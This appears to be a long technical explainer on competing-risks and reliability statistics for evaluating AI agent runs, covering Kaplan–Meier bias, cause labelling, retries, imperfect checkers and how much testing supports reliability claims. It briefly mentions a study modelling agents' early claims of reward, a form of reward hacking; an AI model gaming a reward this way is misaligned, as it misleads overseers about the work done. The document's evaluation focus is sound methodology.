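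## Several ways for a run to end

A run can end in at least five ways, but a Markov chain with one success state and one failure state groups all failures together.

| Ending | What happens |
|---|---|
| Correct completion | The agent submits its work and the scorer accepts it |
| Wrong answer | The agent submits its work and the scorer rejects it |
| Giving up | The agent stops and reports that it can't do the task |
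| Budget exhausted | The run reaches its limit on steps, tokens or time |
| Crash | The software around the agent, or the model's provider, breaks down |

A pass/fail score usually merges the last four, but some benchmarks keep them separate. *Done, But Not Sure* (2026), which tests agents in simulated physical environments, separates runs that the agent ended with a report from runs that used up their steps or contained too many invalid actions. In *AGIBenchmark*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) recorded why each run ended, covering 1,080 runs by 15 models on travel, office and programming tasks.

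Statisticians call such endings competing risks, because the first to occur prevents the others. Rodríguez (2001), in *Competing Risks*, gives the example of women who start using an intrauterine device. They may stop because they accidentally become pregnant, the device comes out, or they have it removed for medical or personal reasons.

### A hazard for each ending

The cause-specific hazard λ_k(t) is the rate at which runs end in way k at time t, among the runs still going. Successful completion has a hazard too. The hazards of all the endings add up to the total hazard, and S(t) is now the probability that a run is still going at time t.

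The cumulative incidence F_k(t) is the probability that a run has ended in way k by time t:

F_k(t) = ∫₀ᵗ S(u) λ_k(u) du

The formula multiplies the chance that a run is still going at time u by the rate at which such runs end in way k, and adds up the results. At any time t, S(t) and the incidences of all the endings sum to 1.

Suppose an agent has a constant hazard of 0.02 per step for a fatal slip (a chance mistake that ends the run), 0.01 for giving up and 0.02 for completing the task. The total hazard is 0.05, so S(t) = exp(−0.05t), and the incidence of slips is

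F(t) = (0.02 / 0.05) × (1 − exp(−0.05t))

The last column of the table shows the Kaplan–Meier estimate of the risk of a slip when an analyst treats runs that ended in other ways as censored.

| Step | Slipped | Gave up | Completed | Still running | Slips, with other endings censored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 16% | 8% | 16% | 61% | 18% |
| 50 | 37% | 18% | 37% | 8% | 63% |
| 100 | 40% | 20% | 40% | 1% | 86% |

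By step 50, 37% of runs have ended in a slip, but the Kaplan–Meier method gives 63%. It also gives 39% for giving up and 63% for completion, so the three estimates add up to more than 100%. When estimating slips, the method treats runs that finished or gave up as censored and assumes they could still slip later, which is impossible. Alberge, Varoquaux and Abécassis explain in *The Loss or the Architecture?* (2026) that the method estimates the risk of one ending in a world where the others don't exist.

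The mistake is common in medicine. Jeanselme, Tom and Barrett (2025), in *Competing Risks*, cite a review of 50 studies which found that 70% had competing risks and that more than half of those handled them inadequately. They also prove that the error, as a share of the inflated estimate, equals the chance that a run due to slip by time t would have ended another way first. In the example this is (63 − 37)/63, or about 42%.

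The error is therefore larger for agents that often end their runs in other ways. Take a second agent with the same slip hazard but a hazard of 0.05 for giving up. Only 22% of its runs end in a slip by step 50, while the Kaplan–Meier estimate is still 63%. The second agent slips at the same rate while it works, so it is no more careful than the first. An analyst should compare cause-specific hazards to find out which agent is more careful, and use cumulative incidences to predict how many runs will end in a slip.

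The size of the overestimate also depends on the order of events. In *Measuring Kaplan–Meier Overestimation Under Competing Risks*, Espuny-Pujol (2026) compares two invented groups of 100 patients. In each group, 30 patients relapse and 40 die without relapsing. If all the deaths come first, the Kaplan–Meier estimate of the risk of relapse is 50%, because the 30 relapses occur among the 60 patients still alive. If all the relapses come first, the estimate is 30%, which is correct. Fatal errors in agents' logs tend to come early, so the overestimate should be smaller when an analyst dates each failure to the error rather than to the end of the run.

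### The Aalen–Johansen estimate

The Aalen–Johansen estimate gives the cumulative incidence when some runs are truly censored:

F_k(t) = sum of S(just before tᵢ) × d_k(tᵢ) / r(tᵢ), over all times tᵢ up to t

Here r is the number of runs at risk at time tᵢ, d_k is the number that end in way k at that time, and S is the Kaplan–Meier estimate of the share still running, counting every kind of ending as an event. The table applies this formula to the six invented runs from the Kaplan–Meier example, except that run B now gives up and run E completes the task.

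| Run | Last minute observed | What happened | Runs at risk | Share still running afterwards | Added to the incidence of slips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | Fatal slip | 6 | 0.83 | 1 × 1/6 = 0.17 |
| B | 20 | Gave up | 5 | 0.67 | – |
| C | 25 | Server crashed (censored) | 4 | 0.67 | – |
| D | 40 | Fatal slip | 3 | 0.44 | 0.67 × 1/3 = 0.22 |
| E | 50 | Completed | 2 | 0.22 | – |
| F | 60 | Still running (censored) | 1 | 0.22 | – |

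The estimated incidence of slips within the hour is 39%. Treating runs B and E as censored would give 44%.

To include features such as the model or the tools, an analyst can extend the regression with one row per step. Each row is marked 0 if the run continues and 1, 2 or 3 for a slip, giving up or completion. For each ending k,

ln(h_k / h₀) = α_kt + β_k x

where h₀ is the chance that the run continues past the step. A feature x then has a separate effect on each ending.

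Fine and Gray's model of 1999 uses a different hazard. The subdistribution hazard of a slip is the rate of slips among all runs that haven't slipped, including those that have already finished or given up:

F′(t) / (1 − F(t))

In the example, the subdistribution hazard falls from 0.02 at the start to 0.0026 at step 50, because by then only 8 of every 63 runs that haven't slipped are still going. The agent's risk of a slip while it works stays at 0.02, so an analyst who mistook the subdistribution hazard for the ordinary one would conclude that the agent became much safer.

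Fine and Gray assume that each feature multiplies the subdistribution hazard by a constant factor. The advantage is that a factor above 1 always means a higher cumulative incidence. But an instruction that makes an agent give up sooner will appear to protect against slips, even if the agent works no more carefully.

Published hazard analyses of agents' logs have been simpler. Bogdanov and colleagues modelled a single event, the early claim of a reward, and censored the other runs at step 20. *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (2026) points out that adding other kinds of ending to such a model would be a small extension.

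### Removing one ending

A developer might want to know how many runs would succeed if the agent never gave up. In the example, 37% of runs succeed by step 50 and 18% give up. The same logs could fit different answers, depending on how the runs that gave up would otherwise have gone. If giving up is unrelated to how a run would otherwise have gone, removing it leaves hazards of 0.02 each for a slip and for completion, and the success rate rises to 43%. If the agent gives up only on runs it could never finish, the success rate stays at 37%. If it gives up only on runs it would have finished by step 50, the rate rises to 55%.

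Tsiatis (1975), in *A Nonidentifiability Aspect of the Problem of Competing Risks*, proved that this problem is general. In the usual model, each unit has a hidden time for every cause, which is when that cause would occur if it were the only one. Only the earliest of these times is observed. For any set of cumulative incidences, however precisely known, some set of independent hidden times reproduces them exactly. A model with independent causes therefore fits the data perfectly even when the causes are strongly related, so a good fit is not evidence of independence.

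Tsiatis's example has two causes of death whose hidden times, Y₁ and Y₂, follow

P(Y₁ > t₁ and Y₂ > t₂) = exp(−0.1t₁ − 0.2t₂ − 0.1t₁t₂)

The last term links the two causes. If the first cause were the only one, its hazard would be a constant 0.1, and 67% of animals would survive to age 4. When both causes operate, the observed hazard of the first rises with age t as 0.1 + 0.1t. An analyst who assumed the causes were independent would calculate that only 30% would survive to age 4 if the second cause were removed. Dependence between the ways an agent's run can end could also make the hazard of one of them appear to rise.

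The data still limit what the share of runs that slip by step 50 could be if nothing else could end a run. Bedford and Meilijson, in *The marginal distributions of lifetime variables which right censor each other*, describe Peterson's bounds for a machine with two ways to fail. In the example, these bounds are 37% and 92%. The lower bound assumes that none of the runs that ended in other ways would have slipped by step 50, and the upper bound assumes that all of them would have.

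Covariates can narrow the range to a single value under some conditions. *The identifiability of the competing risks model* (1989) gives such conditions for models in which covariates multiply the hazard and for models in which they speed up or slow down time. As with frailty, the result depends on assumptions about how the covariates act.

Agent testers can take a more direct approach by removing one way for a run to end and repeating the same tasks. They can raise the agent's budget, repair the software that crashed or instruct the agent never to give up.

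### Stuck agents and step limits

A step limit resembles the planned end of a medical trial, which is the least harmful kind of censoring. If every run has the same limit, it doesn't distort the estimated hazards of the other endings before that step. But the runs that reach the limit aren't typical. An agent that isn't capable of getting further often repeats the same failed actions until it runs out of steps, so its log contains no moment of failure.

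In *Knowing When to Stop*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) deliberately blocked some solvable programming tasks, for example by making the folder that the agent had to edit read-only. They gave eight models up to 80 steps per task. In the tasks that only outside help could unblock, the agent had seen enough to recognise this by step 7.5 on average, but about a third of the runs continued until the software stopped them. Reaching the step limit was almost always a sign of a stuck agent, since 98.5% of runs on tasks with no block, or with one that the agent could overcome, finished within it.

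Suppose half of a benchmark's tasks contained such a wall. By these figures, about 96% of the runs that reached the limit would be at a wall. Treating the runs at a wall as ordinary censored runs would mean assuming that, with more steps, they would succeed as often as other runs still going at step 80, when their chance of success would be zero. Each would also count as 80 steps of survival, although its task was impossible from the start, which would lower the estimated hazard of failure.

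A limit on tokens or time also distorts the hazard per step if stuck agents use more of either per step, because the remaining runs make the agent look safer than it is.

Runs on the same blocked tasks also end differently depending on the model. Without a special tool for requesting help, GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra never exhausted their budgets, while Kimi K2.5 did so in at least 73% of its runs. The two Qwen3-Coder models rarely did, because they usually submitted their work and marked it as unverified. An analyst who counted submissions as failures and exhausted budgets as censoring would find a far higher failure hazard for Qwen3-Coder than for Kimi, though none of these models could do the tasks.

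Chen, Zhao and colleagues then gave the agents a tool for handing the task to a person, with instructions on when to use it. On blocked tasks, the share of runs that reached the limit fell from 34% to 7%. The change affected how the agents ended their runs, but they recognised the block no sooner than before.

Blocked tasks could not be completed, so ending a run with a request for help did not reduce its chance of success. On tasks with a temporary fault, ten runs gave up although the fault would have cleared after two failed attempts. Nine of these were by GPT-5.6 Terra, whose success rate on recoverable tasks fell from 70% to 64%. The relationship between giving up and success can therefore differ between kinds of task in the same benchmark, and no single assumption about it would suit both kinds here.

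However, an agent can exhaust its budget on a task that it is able to do. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) restarted agents from successive points in 47 failed runs to estimate the remaining chance of success at each point. It used only tasks that the agent solved in 25 to 75% of attempts, yet 18 of the 47 runs had reached the step limit. In all 47 runs, the outcome was decided before the agent stopped, typically 28% of the way through.

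How to count a run that exhausts its budget depends on the question. For the chance of success within a stated budget, the run is a failure, and Zhu and colleagues score it that way. To learn what a larger budget would achieve, testers have to continue the unfinished runs, because the data up to the limit can't show it. When a run's result is unknown, for example because it can't be scored even after a rerun, Zhu and colleagues calculate the success rate twice, once counting the unknown results as failures and once as successes.

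### Slips, walls and cause labels

Runs can end the same way for different reasons. An agent may submit a wrong answer because it made one careless mistake or because it lacks the knowledge to find the right one. Many researchers therefore add a label for the underlying cause, which a person or a language model assigns after reading the log.

Competing-risks methods need exactly one first event per run, and labels often don't identify it. The labelling rules in *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) allow the same run to be labelled as both a timeout and a programming bug. Using both labels is sensible for a list of problems to fix, but they don't show whether the bug had already ruined the run when time ran out.

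A cause label such as "planning error" also describes only a single run. It can't show whether the agent would make the same error again in a new run, which would happen if the agent could never get past that point in the task.

Errors in the labels cause further trouble. Suppose walls cause 10% of failures on short tasks and 30% on long ones, and a judge mislabels 20% of slips as walls and 20% of walls as slips. The judge will then report 26% and 38%, so a threefold increase looks like an increase of less than half. If analysts know the error rates, they can correct for them:

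true share = (reported share − a) / (1 − a − b)

where a is the chance that the judge labels a slip as a wall and b is the chance of the opposite error.

This correction fails if the judge is less accurate on long logs, which are harder to read. Suppose walls cause 10% of failures at both lengths, and the judge's error rate is 5% on short logs and 20% on long ones. The reported share of walls will rise from 14% to 26% with no change in the agent. Researchers who want to know how causes change with task length should test their judge separately at each length.

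### The mix of failures on longer tasks

*The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, April 2026) presents HORIZON, a benchmark for studying failures on tasks of increasing length. It lengthens tasks by inserting necessary steps or combining several tasks into one. The tasks involve websites, computer operating systems, databases and simulated robots. On the robot tasks, GPT-5-mini's success rate fell from 93% at the shortest length to 41%, 26% and then 7% as the tasks got longer.

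The data include 3,132 runs by GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4, of which 1,995 failed. A language model read the failed runs and assigned them to seven categories. Wang, Bai and colleagues conclude that the mix of failures shifts as tasks get longer, with planning and memory errors becoming dominant. But they published breakdowns only by task type and model, not by task length, so the breakdowns don't demonstrate this shift.

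The mix of failures depends heavily on the type of task. Planning errors account for 95% of failures on robot tasks, 79% on database tasks, 75% on websites and 37% on operating systems. If longer tasks came more often from one of these areas, the overall mix would change with task length even if length itself had no effect. Planning errors make up 65% of GPT-5-mini's failures and 47% of Claude's, but all the labelled database and robot runs are GPT-5-mini's, so this comparison doesn't separate the effect of the model from that of the task type. One chart caption attributes the same percentages to two older models, GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

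A fixed step budget can also change how often runs end in each way. If the limit is 60 steps, an agent that needs 20 steps for a short task and 55 for a long one has only 5 extra steps on the long one. More of its runs on the long task will end at the limit, even if it makes mistakes at the same rate per step.

Wang, Bai and colleagues checked the labels on 40 failed runs. They report Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond what chance would produce:

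κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa was 0.61 between two human experts and 0.84 between the judge and one human. If chance would produce 40% agreement, which is plausible when one category covers more than half of the failures, these values correspond to agreement on about 77% and 90% of runs. The judge's score is good, but it shows only that the judge applied the categories as one person did, and the two experts often differed. Forty runs are also too few to check the judge's accuracy at each task length and in each of the seven categories.

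The categories don't separate slips from obstacles that would stop the agent on every attempt. The closest category to compounding errors is "history error accumulation", which the judge assigned to only 0.1% of failures on operating-system tasks and to none elsewhere. In one published example from this category, a shopping task, the agent found the answer, an order total of $365.42, but kept leaving the page without reporting it until it reached the 60-step limit. This could be an accumulation of errors, as the label suggests, or a loop that the agent would enter on every attempt.

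### Crashes recorded as the agent's mistakes

Some runs fail because a content filter stops them, rather than because an agent makes a mistake or cannot do the task. Wang and colleagues, who traced the origins of errors in 95 failed runs, also searched the text of all 184 runs in Who&When, a public collection that was one of their sources. It includes 58 failed runs of Magentic-One, a system in which an orchestrator directs several other agents. In 26 of these, the model provider's content filter rejected a request from the orchestrator and ended the run. In 25 of those 26, the surrounding software then printed a final answer that no agent had produced.

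The collection's human annotators named one agent as responsible for each failure. In 21 of the 25 runs with such an answer, they named an agent other than the orchestrator, most often the web-browsing agent. Those agents may have made mistakes earlier in the run, but the labels don't record that a crash ended it. The search found no such crash in the other 126 runs, which came from a different system, so the problem may be specific to one piece of software. The search looked for a fixed error message, so it doesn't depend on anyone's judgement about causes.

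Zhu and colleagues found a similar problem with a small model that completed none of their basic tasks. In 64 of its 72 runs, the last message was a text reply instead of an action, which looks like giving up. In 60 of these, the text was an attempted action in a format that the server didn't recognise. The model usually used a recognised format, but a single lapse ended the run. This is a failure for someone choosing an agent, since the agent includes its software, but it is little evidence of whether the model could have done the tasks.

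The reason a run ends can even depend on the machine. Zhu and colleagues carried out eight of their runs twice, with the same random seed but different versions of the graphics driver. All eight pairs diverged, and in three the two runs ended for different reasons.

If the agent made a fatal mistake before a crash, that mistake is the first event and the crash does not affect the analysis. Otherwise, the run is censored at the crash. A content filter may not be a neutral reason for stopping, however, because it reacts to what the agents write and read, and a longer run contains more text that it could reject.

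## Retries, repairs and proof of high reliability

When an agent fails, a user can run it again and a developer can change it before the next attempt. Reliability engineers have long studied systems that people restart and repair. Evaluators can use their methods to estimate how much retries and repairs each help, and how much testing it takes to support a claim of high reliability.

### Failure without wear

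Engineers often draw a product's hazard over its life as a bathtub curve. The hazard starts high because units with manufacturing faults break early, then falls and stays low for most of the product's life, and rises again as parts wear out. Part of the early fall is a frailty effect.

Software has no wear-out phase. As Butler and Finelli explain in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), a program contains its faults from the beginning and fails when an input triggers one of them. If each input has a chance p of causing a failure and K inputs arrive per hour, the chance of at least one failure in t hours is

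1 − (1 − p)^(Kt)

The failure rate per hour therefore depends on what users ask for and how often, not on the program's age. An agent's model doesn't wear out either. But the same input can make it fail in one run and not in the next, so p has to average over runs as well as inputs.

### Counting faults during testing

Reliability-growth models describe a program that testers repair after each failure. The Jelinski–Moranda model of 1972 assumes that the program starts with N faults, that each causes failures at the same rate φ, and that testers remove a fault as soon as it shows itself. After i repairs, the failure rate is

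φ(N − i)

By time t, testers have found any particular fault with probability 1 − e^(−φt), so on average they have found N(1 − e^(−φt)) of them. The Goel–Okumoto model of 1979 uses a curve of the same form but lets the total number of faults vary by chance. The expected number of failures by time t is

a(1 − e^(−bt))

where a is the expected total number of faults and b is the rate at which each one shows itself. With a = 100 and b = 0.02 per hour, testers find about 63 faults in the first 50 hours and 23 in the next 50. The failure rate falls from 2 per hour at the start to 0.27 per hour after 100 hours.

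Both models treat all faults as equally easy to find. Littlewood and Strigini argue in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (1993) that some faults cause failures much more often than others. Testers find those first, so each later repair removes less of the risk. In their data from a command and control system, the estimated mean time to the next failure grew less than fourfold while total testing time grew almost twelvefold. They also cite a study of large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of operation.

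Test results predict failures in use only if the test inputs resemble the real ones. John Musa's operational profile is a list of the kinds of request a system will receive, with the expected share of each, and testers draw test cases in the same proportions. Suppose an agent succeeds on 99% of simple refunds and 80% of disputed charges. If disputes make up a tenth of requests, the agent fails on 2.9% of requests. If their share rises to half, the same agent fails on 10.5%.

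Agents break several of these assumptions. A developer can seldom remove one fault in isolation, because retraining a model or rewriting its instructions may change its behaviour on every task and so add new faults. Littlewood and Strigini note that repairs can add faults to ordinary programs too, and that in some large systems a further repair eventually becomes as likely to do harm as good. Users also change what they ask for, and may give harder tasks to an agent that has improved.

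Not every failure comes from a removable fault. Chen, Bastani and Tsao (1995), in *On the Reliability of AI Planning Software in Real-Time Applications*, pointed out that AI planning programs can fail even after programmers have fixed all the bugs. An agent's repeatable failures resemble the faults in a growth model, but its chance mistakes do not.

Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, recommend treating each update as a repair whose effect developers must check. Developers would compare failures per task-hour or per tool call before and after the update, and retest whatever it affects. To do this, they would need to log how much work the agent did as well as how often it failed. Pan, Hong and Xie know of no collection of such records for agents in use.

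### Self-driving cars in California

Records of this kind do exist for self-driving cars. Companies that test them on California's public roads must report the miles driven and every disengagement, which occurs when the software fails or the test driver has to take control. Hong, Min and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Systems Using Recurrent Events Data*, analysed 479 disengagements by four companies between December 2017 and November 2019. The same car can disengage many times, so they modelled a rate of repeated events instead of a single time of failure. For car i on day t, the rate is

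λᵢ(t) = λ₀(t) × xᵢ(t)

where xᵢ(t) is the distance driven that day, in thousands of miles, and λ₀(t) is the company's disengagement rate per 1,000 miles. They fitted three formulas from software reliability to λ₀, one of which includes the Goel–Okumoto curve as a special case, and checked them against a flexible curve.

Pan and colleagues reanalysed the same data using monthly totals. The table's fourth column gives the trend from the best of the three formulas, and the last column gives the monthly change from the reanalysis with its approximate 95% interval.

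| Company | Miles driven | Disengagements | Rate per 1,000 miles, start to end | Monthly change in the reanalysis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 2.7 million | 224 | 0.1 to 0.05 | −2% (−5% to +1%) |
| Cruise | 1.3 million | 154 | 0.2 to 0.05 | −7% (−9% to −5%) |
| Pony AI | 191,000 | 43 | 10 to 0.1 | −14% (−20% to −6%) |
| Zoox | 98,000 | 58 | Constant at 0.6 | +1% (−4% to +5%) |

Hong and colleagues concluded that reliability was improving overall. The reanalysis supports this for Cruise and Pony AI but not for Waymo. Waymo's monthly disengagement counts varied about twice as much as expected under a Poisson model, and with the margin of error widened to match, its decline was indistinguishable from no change. Pony AI's very high starting rate is also doubtful, because all of its disengagements in the first 200 days came from two cars that drove very little.

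Hong and colleagues also used a gamma frailty for each car to test whether some of a company's cars were more prone to disengage than others. They found almost no variation, in contrast to Proschan's aircraft. Cars running the same software may well behave alike, but the cars averaged fewer than two disengagements each, so the test could easily have missed moderate differences.

A falling disengagement rate doesn't prove that the software became safer. Test drivers may have grown more willing to let it continue, or companies may have chosen easier routes, and the data don't include road type or speed. The count also misses dangerous behaviour that no driver interrupted. A record of how often people take over from an agent would have the same weaknesses.

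### Retries and checkpoints

Running an agent again is quicker than repairing it, but the user needs a way to recognise a correct result. With a perfect checker and independent attempts, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^n

Allowing five attempts per task raises an agent's success rate from 50% to 97% if every attempt has an independent 50% chance of success, but the rate stays at 50% if the agent always solves half the tasks and can never solve the rest.

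A checker can also inspect the work at checkpoints along the way. When it rejects a part, the agent returns to the last approved checkpoint and repeats only that part. The table compares the two methods for tasks with four equally risky quarters.

| Method, with a perfect checker | Every task has a 50% chance | Chances spread evenly from 0 to 100% | Half the tasks are walls |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 50% | 50% | 50% |
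| Up to five attempts at the whole task | 97% | 83% | 50% |
| Up to five attempts at each quarter | Over 99.9% | 97% | 50% |

Real tasks differ in difficulty, so retries usually gain less than the first column suggests. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) gives the example of Llama-3-8B, an older model that solves a set of 128 mathematics problems 27% of the time on average. If the problems were equally hard, ten attempts would solve 96% of them. The measured success rates imply only 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the problems. Switching to Gemma-7B, another model of that generation, would help less than one might hope because the two models tend to struggle with the same problems (their success rates across problems had a correlation of 0.80).

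Checkpoints help most on long tasks whose risk is spread over many steps. In the earlier example of 687 steps, each with a 99% chance of success, five attempts at the whole task raise the success rate from 0.1% to 0.5%, but five attempts at each tenth of the task raise it to 73%. If the same overall risk lay in a single step, checkpoints would leave the success rate at 0.5%. A large gain from checkpoints is therefore evidence of compounding errors, if the checker gives the agent no other help.

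Frequent checks cost more but waste less work. In *Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (Zhao, Guo and colleagues, 2026), the expected cost of a task of n steps with a check after every k steps is

(n/k)(k + c)(1 − ε)^(−k)

where ε is the chance of an error at each step and c is the cost of a check relative to one step. When errors are rare and checks are cheap, the best interval is close to √(c/ε) steps. With a 5% error rate and a check that costs about as much as a step, it is roughly four steps.

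Zhao, Guo and colleagues tested periodic checks with GPT-6 Astra on chains of 16 calculations with very large numbers. Without checks, 51 of 100 chains ended correctly. On a separate set of 100 chains, a program checked the result after every four steps and sent the model back when the result was wrong, and 99 ended correctly. With checks, a chain took the equivalent of about 25 steps on average instead of 16.

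A constant error rate of 4.9% per step implies an average of 1.22 attempts for each four-step segment, close to the measured average of 1.21. The forecast was accurate even though error rates varied sharply from one point in a chain to another, so its accuracy doesn't show that every step was equally risky.

### Checkers that make mistakes

Many tasks have no perfect checker. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) points out that unit tests, the small automatic tests that programmers write for their code, let some wrong solutions through. Suppose a checker accepts every correct answer and a share f of wrong ones, and the agent submits the first answer it accepts. By Iyengar's formula, the chance of submitting a correct answer within n attempts is

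(p/s) × (1 − (1 − s)^n), where s = p + f(1 − p)

Here s is the chance that the checker accepts an attempt, whether right or wrong. As n grows, the success rate rises toward a ceiling of p/s. With p = 0.5 and f = 0.1, five attempts give 89% and the ceiling is 91%. On a hard task with p = 0.05 and the same f, the ceiling is 34%.

Retries do harm at a capability wall, where every answer is wrong. If the checker has a 10% chance of accepting each wrong answer (f = 0.1), the chance that it accepts one within five attempts is 41%. If half of a benchmark's tasks are walls, the success rate stays at 50%, while the share of all tasks that end in an accepted wrong answer rises from 5% with one attempt to about 20% with five.

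Adding checkers helps only if they make different mistakes. Iyengar found that a third of the wrong answers on one mathematics benchmark fooled at least six of eight language-model judges. A majority vote would accept all of these. With unlimited attempts, a vote beats a single judge only if it raises the acceptance rate of correct answers by a larger factor than the acceptance rate of wrong ones.

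Mistakes that pass a checkpoint compound in the same way as unchecked errors. With a 5% error rate per step and a checker that catches 90% of the errors, about 0.5% of accepted steps are wrong, so a 100-step task succeeds 59% of the time. The success rate would be 0.6% without any checks and 100% with a perfect checker and unlimited retries.

When agents are in use, a retry can also repeat an action that has already changed the outside world. An agent might send a payment, receive an error message although the payment went through, and send it again. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) tests software that checks whether the action has already taken effect before retrying it. The check improved reliability without any change to the model.

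### How many tasks a claim requires

Extrapolated curves disagree widely about 99% horizons, so a claim of high reliability needs direct tests. If an agent's failure rate is p, it completes n independent tasks without a failure with probability (1 − p)^n. Showing at 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.1% takes 2,995 tasks without a failure, because that is the smallest n for which this probability is at most 5% at p = 0.001. In general, the number of tasks needed at this confidence level is about 3 divided by the small failure rate to be ruled out.

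According to *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019), 95% confidence here means that if the true failure rate were above the limit, a test with no failures would have had at most a 5% chance of occurring. It does not mean that the rate has a 95% chance of being below the limit, because that probability also depends on what was known before the test.

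An agent needs a failure rate well below the limit to pass reliably. If its true failure rate is 0.05%, half the limit, it has a 22% chance of completing 3,000 tasks without a failure. One failure raises the number of tasks required to about 4,740.

The tasks must also be independent draws from the operational profile. Ten runs of each of 300 tasks provide less evidence than 3,000 different tasks, because runs of the same task tend to end the same way. If they always did, the test would support a failure-rate limit no lower than 1%. The scorer must be more accurate than the agent. After an update, the old results apply only to the extent that the new version behaves like the old one.

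### The case against proof by testing

Some systems need far higher reliability than this. Butler and Finelli considered aircraft software that must have no more than a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. At that rate, its mean time to failure is about ten billion hours, or more than a million years. Even with 10,000 copies tested at once, the first failure would take 114 years on average.

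Reliability-growth models don't avoid this problem. In one experiment that Butler and Finelli use, a program's chance of failure per input fell from 98% to 0.08% as programmers removed bugs. If the trend continued, they would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the aircraft standard, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

Nor does a majority vote among several programs, because showing that they almost never fail together would again take too much testing.

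Butler and Finelli allow one exception, for systems that receive inputs rarely and that testers can run much faster than real time. If a system receives one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, testing is expected to take 16 days. Testers can run many agent tests in parallel, but a long task may take hours to run and longer to score.

Littlewood and Strigini reach a similar conclusion by a Bayesian argument, which starts from a prior belief about the failure rate and updates it with the test results. For an observer who begins with almost no knowledge, the chance that a program runs for another t hours after t₀ hours without failure is

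t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 hours without failure, a program has an even chance of lasting another 1,000. Claiming much more than that requires strong prior beliefs, and Littlewood and Strigini doubt that other evidence can justify such beliefs. Even if a development method has succeeded on all of its first ten projects, its estimated chance of succeeding on the next is only 11/12, or 92%.

Littlewood and Strigini (2011) later replied to readers of that paper in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, denying that they had set a fixed numerical limit. What testers can show depends on the system and the available evidence, and faster computers now allow much longer simulated tests. The main doubt then becomes whether the test conditions and scoring are right. Littlewood and Strigini also disagree with engineers who cite their argument to defend certification without any numerical evidence.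 They think uncertainty about whether a system is safe enough is a reason to state probabilities openly.

They would now give more weight to evidence that a program contains no relevant faults, since such a program would never fail. A short, simple program could plausibly have no such faults, but *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) rules this out for self-driving cars because they depend on imperfect machine learning. The same objection applies to agents.

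Researchers who assess self-driving cars have developed a more cautious Bayesian method. In *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020), the assessor states only a partial belief, such as 80% confidence that the failure rate is below one in a thousand, and the analysis uses the most pessimistic prior consistent with that belief. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes an extension in which a company starts with a small deployment and expands it as failure-free experience accumulates.

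*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) uses a similar method to carry evidence from one set of driving conditions to another, such as from winter to summer. The assessor must state how confident they are that the new conditions are at least as safe as the old. To apply the method to an updated agent, the assessor would have to make the same judgement about the new version, which is hard to justify because an update can add faults.

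The impossibility results concern failure rates around one in a billion. Ordinary testing can establish a limit of 0.1% if suitable tasks and an accurate scorer exist. For higher-stakes uses that need lower failure rates, Littlewood and Strigini suggest designing the software's surroundings so that safety doesn't depend on extreme reliability. They cite British nuclear guidelines from the early 1990s, under which a safety case could never assume that critical software fails less often than once in 10,000 demands. Independent safety mechanisms had to provide any further reliability required. Pan and colleagues recommend a similar approach for AI systems, with controls on irreversible actions until field experience shows that the safeguards work.
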